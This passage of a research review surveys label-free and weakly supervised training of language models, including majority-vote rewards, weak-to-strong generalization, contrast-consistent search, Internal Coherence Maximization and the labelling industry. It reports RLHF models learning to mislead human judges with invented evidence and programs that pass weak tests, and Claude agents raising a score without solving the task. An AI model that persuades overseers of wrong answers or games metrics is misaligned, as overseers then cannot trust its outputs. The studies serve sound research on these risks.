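Other researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards all information in the minority answers, which sometimes include the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give more weight to answers the model wrote confidently. In one of their examples, a wrong answer gets three of eight votes and the right answer gets two, but the right answer wins when the votes are weighted by confidence. Their full method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four maths tests from 47.6 per cent before training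 to 62.2 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for a plain vote.

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) add a second vote in *Dual Consensus*. They briefly train a copy of the model to avoid its usual answers, sample from the copy, and choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer with 60 per cent of the first vote and 10 per cent of the second has a harmonic mean of 17 per cent, so it would lose to an answer with 30 per cent of both. The method raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on eight tests from 27.3 to 31.4 per cent, compared with 27.8 for a plain vote and 31.5 for gold labels. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it added only 0.7 points to the plain vote's 50.2, while gold labels reached 53.5.

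These changes still depend on the model's own judgement. If it is confidently and consistently wrong, a weighted vote or a second vote may be wrong too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a false but popular answer gaining votes from round to round. It uses an outside tool to correct the answer, which makes the method partly dependent on outside checks.

### Gains that have little to do with the reward

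A higher score after label-free training does not prove that the votes were informative. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that Qwen models improve even with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness. In their own measurements, a random reward produced no consistent push towards the gold direction at any batch size, which makes such gains harder to attribute to the reward. The improvement must come from some other effect of training, such as making a useful behaviour more frequent.

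Contamination is another possibility. If a model saw the test problems and their solutions during pretraining, sharpening could make it more likely to give a half-remembered answer without improving its reasoning. Wilson and colleagues found only one of their 134 hard test problems word for word in the reinforcement learning data. This makes contamination at that stage less likely, but it does not show whether Qwen's pretraining text contained the problems or their solutions.

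Both doubts mainly concern the size of the reported gains. They do not account for the gradient comparison on Llama models or the success of *Dual Consensus* on one of them. A stronger experiment would compare votes with random rewards on several model families, using problems written after pretraining ended. If votes did much better, it would be hard to attribute the benefit to memory or formatting.

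### When the method should work

Training on a model's own agreement is most likely to work when the model already solves a good share of the problems and its answers are short enough for a program to compare. This suits mathematics but rules out most writing. The model's mistakes should also differ from one problem to the next. If it has learned a common misconception, the majority vote will favour the same error on many questions, and a larger batch will only reinforce it. Voting is still safer than rewarding confidence, because confidence can favour one style of answer on every problem.

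The labels should come from the current model. Wilson and colleagues relabelled a later batch with votes from the original base model. Those votes were right on 33 per cent of problems, almost as many as the current model's 35 per cent, but they produced only 63 per cent of the gold update, compared with 98 per cent for the current model's votes.

The evidence conflicts on how many problems to use. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, because errors on repeated ones could accumulate. In experiments by He and colleagues, repeating a few dozen problems was safe, but using thousands led to collapse. The disagreement may arise because Wilson and colleagues stopped training early. Until someone tests both choices over the same long run, a small set of problems or a short training run is the cautious option.

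Whichever a developer chooses, the reward keeps rising as the model gets worse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. He et al. propose using the step at which collapse occurs to predict how much a model would gain from training with gold labels. Across seven models, the prediction was good and took less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training. Detecting collapse requires gold labels, because they define it as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent, although they describe the method as needing none. A developer who wants to stop before the decline will usually need some too, at least for a small test set.

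## Supervising answers that people cannot judge

Gold labels can correct a model that has begun to make errors, but only if someone knows the right answers. People know them for school maths, but for other tasks there may be nobody available who does. For example, a model might write a million lines of code, far more than any reviewer could check. Developers can still train a model on a person's verdict about such code, but the label then records only what looked right to that person.

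Training reinforces whatever answers the judge approves, including wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and a judge approves 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. The judge then approves 65 per cent of all answers. If the model learns to argue so well that the judge approves 70 per cent of the wrong answers, overall approval rises to 80 per cent, although the model still answers only half of the questions correctly.

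### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human judges and ordinary training methods. In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The researchers compared these verdicts with reliable answers. Several readers without a time limit had settled the reading questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

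The team compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general votes between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

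| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

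Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which exposed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test a student wrote for it but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program that the model before RLHF wrote for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but failed the student's first test.

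The flawed reward seems to be the main cause of this result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the share of wrong answers that judges approved rose much less. Laziness does not explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

The three-minute limit made the reading task unusually hard, because a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the language model still learned to exploit that reward model. Both language models were small. The same training might have improved a stronger model's correctness more, but it might also have made that model more persuasive.

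The team also tried to use a probe to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal values. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, although it worked almost perfectly on a different model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

A developer could accept that the labels will contain mistakes and hope that the model learns something better than it is shown. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the human judge. The small model gets many answers wrong, but the researchers know the right ones and can measure what happens. Their experiment has three steps:

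1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels, as a ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 and the ceiling model 85, the PGR is 10/25, or 0.4. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

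A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task the developer wants. The supervisor's mistakes were also hard to copy, and larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about 10 million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Results varied greatly by task:

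| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Often above 0.5 for the largest students; about 0.25 with the smallest supervisor | Nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor, using a confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 0.4 for some small gaps | Higher when models of intermediate size pass the labels upwards |
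| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 higher after next-token training on the answers |

The confidence loss adds a term that reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they differ from the labels. It resembles the confidence rewards in label-free reinforcement learning and should fail in the same way when the student is confidently wrong. It helped most here when the gap between the models was large, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

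When the gap between the student and the supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the weak labels, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that point required gold labels.

The poor result on ChatGPT preferences is the most worrying because RLHF depends on predicting such preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to models more capable than the people judging them.

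They also named two reasons why even their better results might be too optimistic. A model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people think, so it may copy a human judge's mistakes more readily than it copies a small model's. The pretraining text also probably included examples of people doing many of these tasks well, and an ability that no person has ever demonstrated might be harder to bring out. In an experiment that partly addresses the second point, a student that had learned from images without category labels still did much better than the weak classifier that supervised it.

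Later work has clarified the conditions for success. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error based on the supervisor's accuracy and how well its stated confidence matches that accuracy. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models trained on weak labels and tested on a different kind of preference, where improvements on familiar data may not carry over.

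The highest score so far comes from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from April 2026, two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat data. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The student had only 4 billion parameters and the supervisor 0.5 billion. Anthropic says the agents sometimes found unexpected ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the agents were searching for whatever raised the PGR, which cannot be calculated without gold labels. A developer would not have those labels for a task that people cannot judge.

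### Training on easy cases

A developer can train a model on reliable labels for easy questions instead of doubtful labels for hard ones, an approach called easy-to-hard generalization. For example, a chemist who cannot judge a model's proposal for a new catalyst can still grade its answers to textbook questions. If the model learns from those grades to give its best-supported answer, it may do the same when proposing a catalyst.

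In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge whether worked solutions to school maths problems were correct. They also cite earlier work in which probes trained on simple factual statements generalised to harder multiple-choice questions.

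The method's weakness is that easy cases fit more than one rule. "Approve what is true" and "approve what a competent person would call true" give the same labels on every textbook question and differ only on hard cases, where nobody can supply a label to show which rule the model has learned. More easy examples cannot distinguish the two rules, however carefully people label them. Weak labels on hard cases have a similar problem, because a model that predicts the judge's verdict fits them better than one that reports the truth.

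### Contrast-consistent search

A more radical approach uses no labels and looks for what the model already represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that truth has a structure one can search for, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small probe on its internal values.

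For each yes-or-no question, a program writes two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the model on both and records the internal values. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the program subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". The probe then turns each set of values into a probability that the statement is true. If these are *p*₁ for the "Yes" version and *p*₂ for the "No" version, the loss is:

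loss = (*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe trained on this term alone could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is low.

| *p*₁ ("Yes") | *p*₂ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
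| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better on the test, which takes a little information from gold labels. They also described a way to avoid using the labels in principle.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on gold labels gave 83.7 per cent. CCS also seemed robust to misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of direct answers from one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The unfamiliar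 format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, because the researchers saw similar behaviour when the added answers were correct.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that minimising the loss does not guarantee that a probe detects truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by detecting any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. If it outputs *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₂ = 0 for questions that have the property, and *p*₁ = 0 and *p*₂ = 1 for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero for every question.

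This proves only that such probes exist. They might be too complex for a simple probe to represent, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes learned to distinguish perfectly between prompts ending in "Banana" and those ending in "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

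In a more realistic version, the researchers chose an opinion of the review at random, and the prompt attributed it to an expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In a third test, the prompt gave no opinion on the text in question but explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies but stayed accurate on other subjects. Two simpler unsupervised methods were mostly unaffected in that test, although they had failed in the other two.

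Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency rules to have the same problem. To predict text from the internet, a model needs to represent what many kinds of people believe, and a set of false beliefs can be as consistent as a set of true ones. They acknowledge that their experiments don't quite establish that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. In the second test, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one Alice had used.

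### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues, whose unsupervised Claude assistant came up earlier, tried to narrow the search by asking for more than consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), chooses labels for a whole set of examples at once. It looks for labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α × (the sum of ln P(each label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − the number of contradictions

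They illustrate the score with four statements, in substance these:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests.

Statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true, nor can statements 3 and 4. The table uses invented probabilities and sets α to 50, the researchers' usual starting value. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each direction.

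| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | α × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third set of labels scores badly because no familiar idea of harm makes both lying and correct code the worse choice. The second set is as orderly as the first, but it reverses what the model learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining, and CCS cannot rule out such a reversal.

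Labelling everything true gets the best score in this example, because a model that has seen three "true" labels readily predicts a fourth. The penalty for contradictions is too small to prevent this, so the program also repairs contradictions as it searches:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
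3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two and keeps the one that scores highest.
4. It accepts the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, it accepts the change with probability *e*^(−fall/*T*), then returns to step 2.

*T* starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at the first step but only about 2 per cent at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the program from settling too soon on a poor set of labels. On average, the search took two to four steps per example. The repairs mattered a great deal in comparisons of chatbot answers, where the search nearly always gave every example the same label if the researchers left consistency out.

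They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) | 63.0% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53.0% |
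| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) | – |

The team found these results suspiciously good, so they removed the gold labels from the files and ran the search again. One member also reproduced the findings with separate code and a Claude model. The models may still have memorised test answers from the public datasets, though the base models did little better than guessing when asked directly.

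The blog task, predicting a blogger's gender, comes closest to a case where people cannot judge the answers. Five people who tried it were right only 60 per cent of the time, but gold labels existed because the bloggers had stated their gender. The model evidently had an ability that most people lack, and ICM brought it out without their help. ICM's advantage over human labels on Alpaca is less impressive, because each training example was labelled by one person, while the test used the majority view of four. ICM predicted that majority view better than a single annotator did, but people still defined the right answer.

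ICM labels also worked better than labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, mistakes in ICM labels will also be harder to spot, because they will be consistent with the model's other answers.

For the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, the labels covered 5,000 pairs of answers, and the only instruction was to judge which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model ran for 250,000 attempts. On chat questions, the assistant improved 2.5 times as fast as the one trained with human labels. However, a different reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants, so the comparison doesn't show whether users were better served. The unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on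 5,000 human labels. On two particularly hard test sets, only the model trained on human labels was clearly better than guessing.

The researchers suggest using the method to make the comparisons in constitutional AI, but people would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

It also cannot supply a preference that the model has no basis for inferring, as the test with poems about the sun showed. In practice, a developer could state such a preference in the instructions, which the researchers deliberately did not do. The problem is harder when the developer's instructions are clear but the resulting labels follow a different criterion.

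### When something else is more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested for this. A feature is salient if it stands out in a model's internal values or predictions. Standard test sets rarely contain anything more salient than the right answer, so the team built some that did. They compared probes, including CCS, with prompting methods and with the probe trained on comparisons of numbers. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back into its prompt.

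One test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to identify which of two maths solutions was correct. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. The professor's opinion was apparently much more salient to the model than the punctuation or grammar.

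They found a similar problem in political claims, including politicians' statements, that a fact-checking website had rated. Every method's answers followed political leaning when the question was whether a claim was left-wing, as they should. But when the question was whether a claim was factually correct, the answers still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy for nearly all methods, except those that pooled many probes. On news-site comments, most methods meant to find sexually explicit remarks identified toxic remarks at least as well. In each case, a developer would receive a tidy set of labels for a different question from the one intended.

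Unbalanced data are another problem for CCS. Someone searching for rare errors will have mostly correct examples, and cannot know the proportions without labels. If every solution in the training set is correct, every version ending in "true" is right and every version ending in "false" is wrong. CCS subtracts the average of each group to remove the effect of the last word, which should also remove the difference between right and wrong. CCS did perform much worse in this situation. But it performed as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, although the same reasoning applies, and the researchers could not explain why.

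Some questions have no right answer for a method to find. The team mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this as:

relative confidence = (half the variance of the maths scores) / (variance of all the scores together)

If the maths and opinion scores have equal averages and variances of 4 and 1 respectively, the result is 2/2.5, or 0.8. If the variances are also equal, it is 0.5. No method without gold labels for the task reached 0.6, even though some ranked correct maths solutions above wrong ones more than 80 per cent of the time. A user therefore could not have taken a confident score as a sign that the question had an answer. Mixing maths with politics is artificial, as the researchers admit, and some methods may have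 reacted mainly to the change of subject.

Attempts to repair these faults have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar internal values and correcting each group separately to reduce the influence of a distracting feature. Canavan and colleagues found that this hardly helped when the distracting feature was the professor's opinion. They also tried pooling many probes and combining CCS with labelled easy cases, and both improved the results sometimes but not reliably. They did not test ICM itself or weak-to-strong training, so their findings are a reason to distrust those methods on similar data but do not prove that they fail.

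### Why the failures can stay silent

In ordinary supervised learning, a model that has learned the wrong thing does badly on a test set with gold labels. A developer who had such a test set for the task would need these methods less.

The other signals are poor substitutes. A probe that has learned to detect bananas instead of truth can have a perfect CCS loss. Labels that follow political leaning may be confident and consistent. A developer who checks a sample by hand may find that the easy cases look fine, because truth and popular opinion agree on them. On hard cases, the developer is in the same position as the judges who approved well-argued mistakes. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. If the method missed these cases, people might not find out until serious harm occurred.

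Developers can at least test for particular faults in advance. They can add an irrelevant word or a stranger's opinion to a prompt, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and check whether the labels change. They can also use more tasks like the blog one, where the judges are unreliable but someone else knows the answer. A method that fails such tests is unsafe to rely on, but passing them doesn't rule out failure on a real task, where the most salient distraction could be one that nobody thought to test.

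## How much human supervision remains

People still supply many things, including gold labels for testing methods. Whether language models have moved away from supervision depends on what one measures. Labels make up a very small share of the training data, but making them takes a large and growing amount of work and money. Their influence on behaviour varies by ability, though it is often much greater than their share of the data would suggest.

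### An open recipe, stage by stage

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of the institute's training recipe. The table covers Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Midtraining is a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text.

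| Stage | Amount | Source of the target or reward | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Next token of web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%) and other text (3%) | The text, and the choice of what to include |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Next token of web pages, PDFs and code (42%) and of synthetic maths, code, questions, reasoning and instructions (58%) | Source texts for models to rewrite, and some labelled research datasets |
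| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | Next token of the midtraining mix (66%), long PDFs (18%) and long PDFs with exercises inserted by a model (16%) | The PDFs |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2.25 million examples | Reasoning and answers written by other models | Some of the prompts |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | A rule that the stronger of two models wrote the better answer | Some of the prompts, and the rule |
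| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Programs (80%) or a language model acting as judge (20%) | Many of the problems, some reference answers, and the checking programs |

Questions with answers, worked reasoning and instructions make up 28 per cent of the midtraining text, and much of this text appears again in the long-context stage. If each fine-tuning example is about 10,000 tokens long, all this material totals roughly 70 billion tokens, or 1.2 per cent of what the model trained on. Including the synthetic maths would raise the share to just under 2 per cent.

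People made few of these labels for Olmo. Nobody compared the 200,000 pairs of answers, for instance. The team took one answer in each pair from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the other from one with 0.6 billion, and counted the first as better. This rule is crude, but training a smaller Olmo to prefer the stronger Qwen model's answers raised its average score from 70.3 to 72.9. Fine-tuning it on those answers alone lowered the score to 64.5.

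Human labels also appear, less obviously, in the midtraining text. About 5 billion tokens of it come from Flan, a collection of rewritten research datasets like those Wei and colleagues used for instruction tuning. Some of this material overlapped with the tests, so Ettinger and colleagues removed more than 60,000 training examples of a single reading test from Flan and similar sources. The base model still predicts these texts token by token, with the same loss as for any other text, but the developers added them to prepare it for following instructions. By the definitions used here, that part of its training is supervised in purpose.

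### Small share, large influence

Ettinger and colleagues kept task data, such as instructions and reasoning, out of the main pretraining stage, partly because there was too little of it and partly because it tends to have an "outsized impact on evaluation results". They added it in midtraining, which raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 48.4 to 69.7 and its code score from 29.8 to 39.7. Not all of this gain came from labels, since the midtraining mixture also contained better web pages and code. For a fairer comparison, the team ran midtraining on an earlier mixture with and without the instructions and reasoning, using the same total number of tokens. Including them raised the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the score on multiple-choice science questions from 63.6 to 64.9.

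The later stages had very uneven effects. Between the end of fine-tuning and the end of a long run of reinforcement learning, the model's score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 37.0 to 68.1. Its score on a broad exam-style test rose only from 85.3 to 86.4, and its score on a test of factual recall fell from 33.1 to 30.9. Labels and rewards largely determined whether the model followed users' instructions, while most of its factual knowledge came from unlabelled text.

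### Human judgement in unlabelled text

Ettinger and colleagues also filtered the web text they used for pretraining, starting with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules, such as removing spam and text in other languages, left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the documents by topic and used a classifier to score their quality.

The team trained the classifier using instruction data, chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as negative examples. A page therefore scored well if it resembled a helpful answer. For each topic, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

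They took this approach from DCLM, an earlier public dataset whose classifier was trained on instruction data and the same Reddit forum. FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, uses labels more directly. Its developers had a Llama model grade a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades, and kept the pages it scored at 3 or above. The grades therefore help determine which pages the language model is trained on, although the model never receives them. Developers can use similar classifiers to remove dangerous content.

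Gold labels, in this case the correct answers to a set of test questions, also helped determine how much training text came from each source, though they were not part of that text. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters each on different mixtures of text. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers, then fitted a formula to find the best mixture. In the final version, 34 billion tokens of maths pages became 152 billion through repetition, the amount of code tripled, and ordinary web text fell from 8.1 to 4.5 trillion tokens. In tests with larger models, the chosen mixture cut the loss on maths answers from 0.719 to 0.617 bits per byte.

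People who wrote web pages also contributed a kind of supervision, as in the earlier example of interview questions about a programming tool. Olmo's developers made more use of this by having a model turn Reddit posts and their comments into 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. The Reddit users who had asked and answered questions in those posts were not trying to train a model.

Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes the general argument that training without labels can still involve human supervision. The paper concerns images, where the human choices are easy to see. Photographers put the main object in the middle of the frame, and a web search for cups mostly returns pictures with the handle on the right. Some training methods depend on such habits because they teach a model that two altered versions of a picture show the same thing, which makes sense if the picture has one main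 object. Lao shows that a family of image models trained this way improved with more pictures of single objects but got worse when the added pictures were more general. People also choose the alterations. Flipping a picture left to right is harmless for most objects but can change the meaning of a road sign.

Only part of this argument applies to language. Next-token prediction doesn't require anyone to decide which changes to a text leave its meaning intact. But the point about data is stronger for text than for images. Lao accepts that some useful regularities in images come from geometry and motion, which exist without people, but a fact about the world gets into text only when a person, or a model trained on people's writing, writes it down.

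### The labelling industry

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where businesses paid people to do small tasks such as labelling data, stopped accepting completed work on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), AI had begun to take over some of these tasks, although Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* points out that the market for labelled data has nevertheless grown. Tasks on Mechanical Turk typically paid a few cents, while newer companies sell the work of experts.

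Mercor is one of the largest of these companies. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 per cent on a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts the annualised revenue of two competitors at over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. These figures are before the companies pay their experts.

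Estimates for the whole industry are much less reliable. *Feeding the machine* reports that investors and insiders put AI companies' spending on training data at over $10 billion a year, mostly by about five companies, but warns that there are no good statistics.

The kind of work people do has changed. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer, called Katya in the article, who took a job with Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in marketing. The advertised pay started at $45 an hour, five times what the crowd workers who wrote SQuAD earned a decade earlier. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. The project stopped without warning two days after she started and was later cancelled.

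Such a list is called a rubric, and it lets a model grade answers in fields where no program can check them. In an invented example, a rubric for a financial memo gives 3 points for the correct growth rate, 2 for naming the main risk and 1 for keeping to a page. A memo that gets the growth rate right and fits on a page but doesn't name the main risk would score 4 out of 6, a reward of 0.67. The expert writes the rubric once, and a grading model can apply it to thousands of answers. These labels are weak, because the rubric may leave out something important and the grading model may misapply it.

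Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If contractors received two-thirds of its revenue, they earned about $410 million in six months. At an average of $45 an hour, that would be about 9 million hours of work, or 12 hours a week per person. Higher average pay would mean fewer hours, but the total would still be far more than InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors worked.

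Developers are also buying environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a website or an office program, with tasks to carry out and a way to check the results. SemiAnalysis explains that AI companies outsource much of the work of copying websites because it takes a lot of routine programming. Barber and Denain, in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor estimated that Anthropic was actually spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The lower figure is probably closer to actual spending for that period, since the $1 billion was only under discussion.

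NVIDIA's published recipes show more clearly how developers use such material. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments and 37 datasets for reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds 2,847 training problems from past programming competitions, each with a program to check the answer. Even with these checks, people set many details of the reward by hand. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), one training run reduced the reward for failed answers longer than 32,768 tokens, and another penalised the model for ignoring a notice to finish.

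Paying for expert work doesn't guarantee good labels. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers have begun testing whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers. Some suppliers reportedly sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, so spending on "human" data may overstate how much data people produced. The article also mentions SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test that OpenAI stopped using. A check of 138 of the test's problems found serious faults in 59.4 per cent.

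### A paradigm shift or a relocation of effort

The case for calling this a paradigm shift is that labels, which once had to teach a model each new task, now often bring out or improve an ability it already has. People can also write a checking program once and use it many times. If a model makes ten passes through NVIDIA's 2,847 competition problems and writes 16 answers to each problem per pass, the checking programs judge 455,520 answers without anyone having to read them. For Olmo 3 Think, a simple rule replaced human comparisons entirely.

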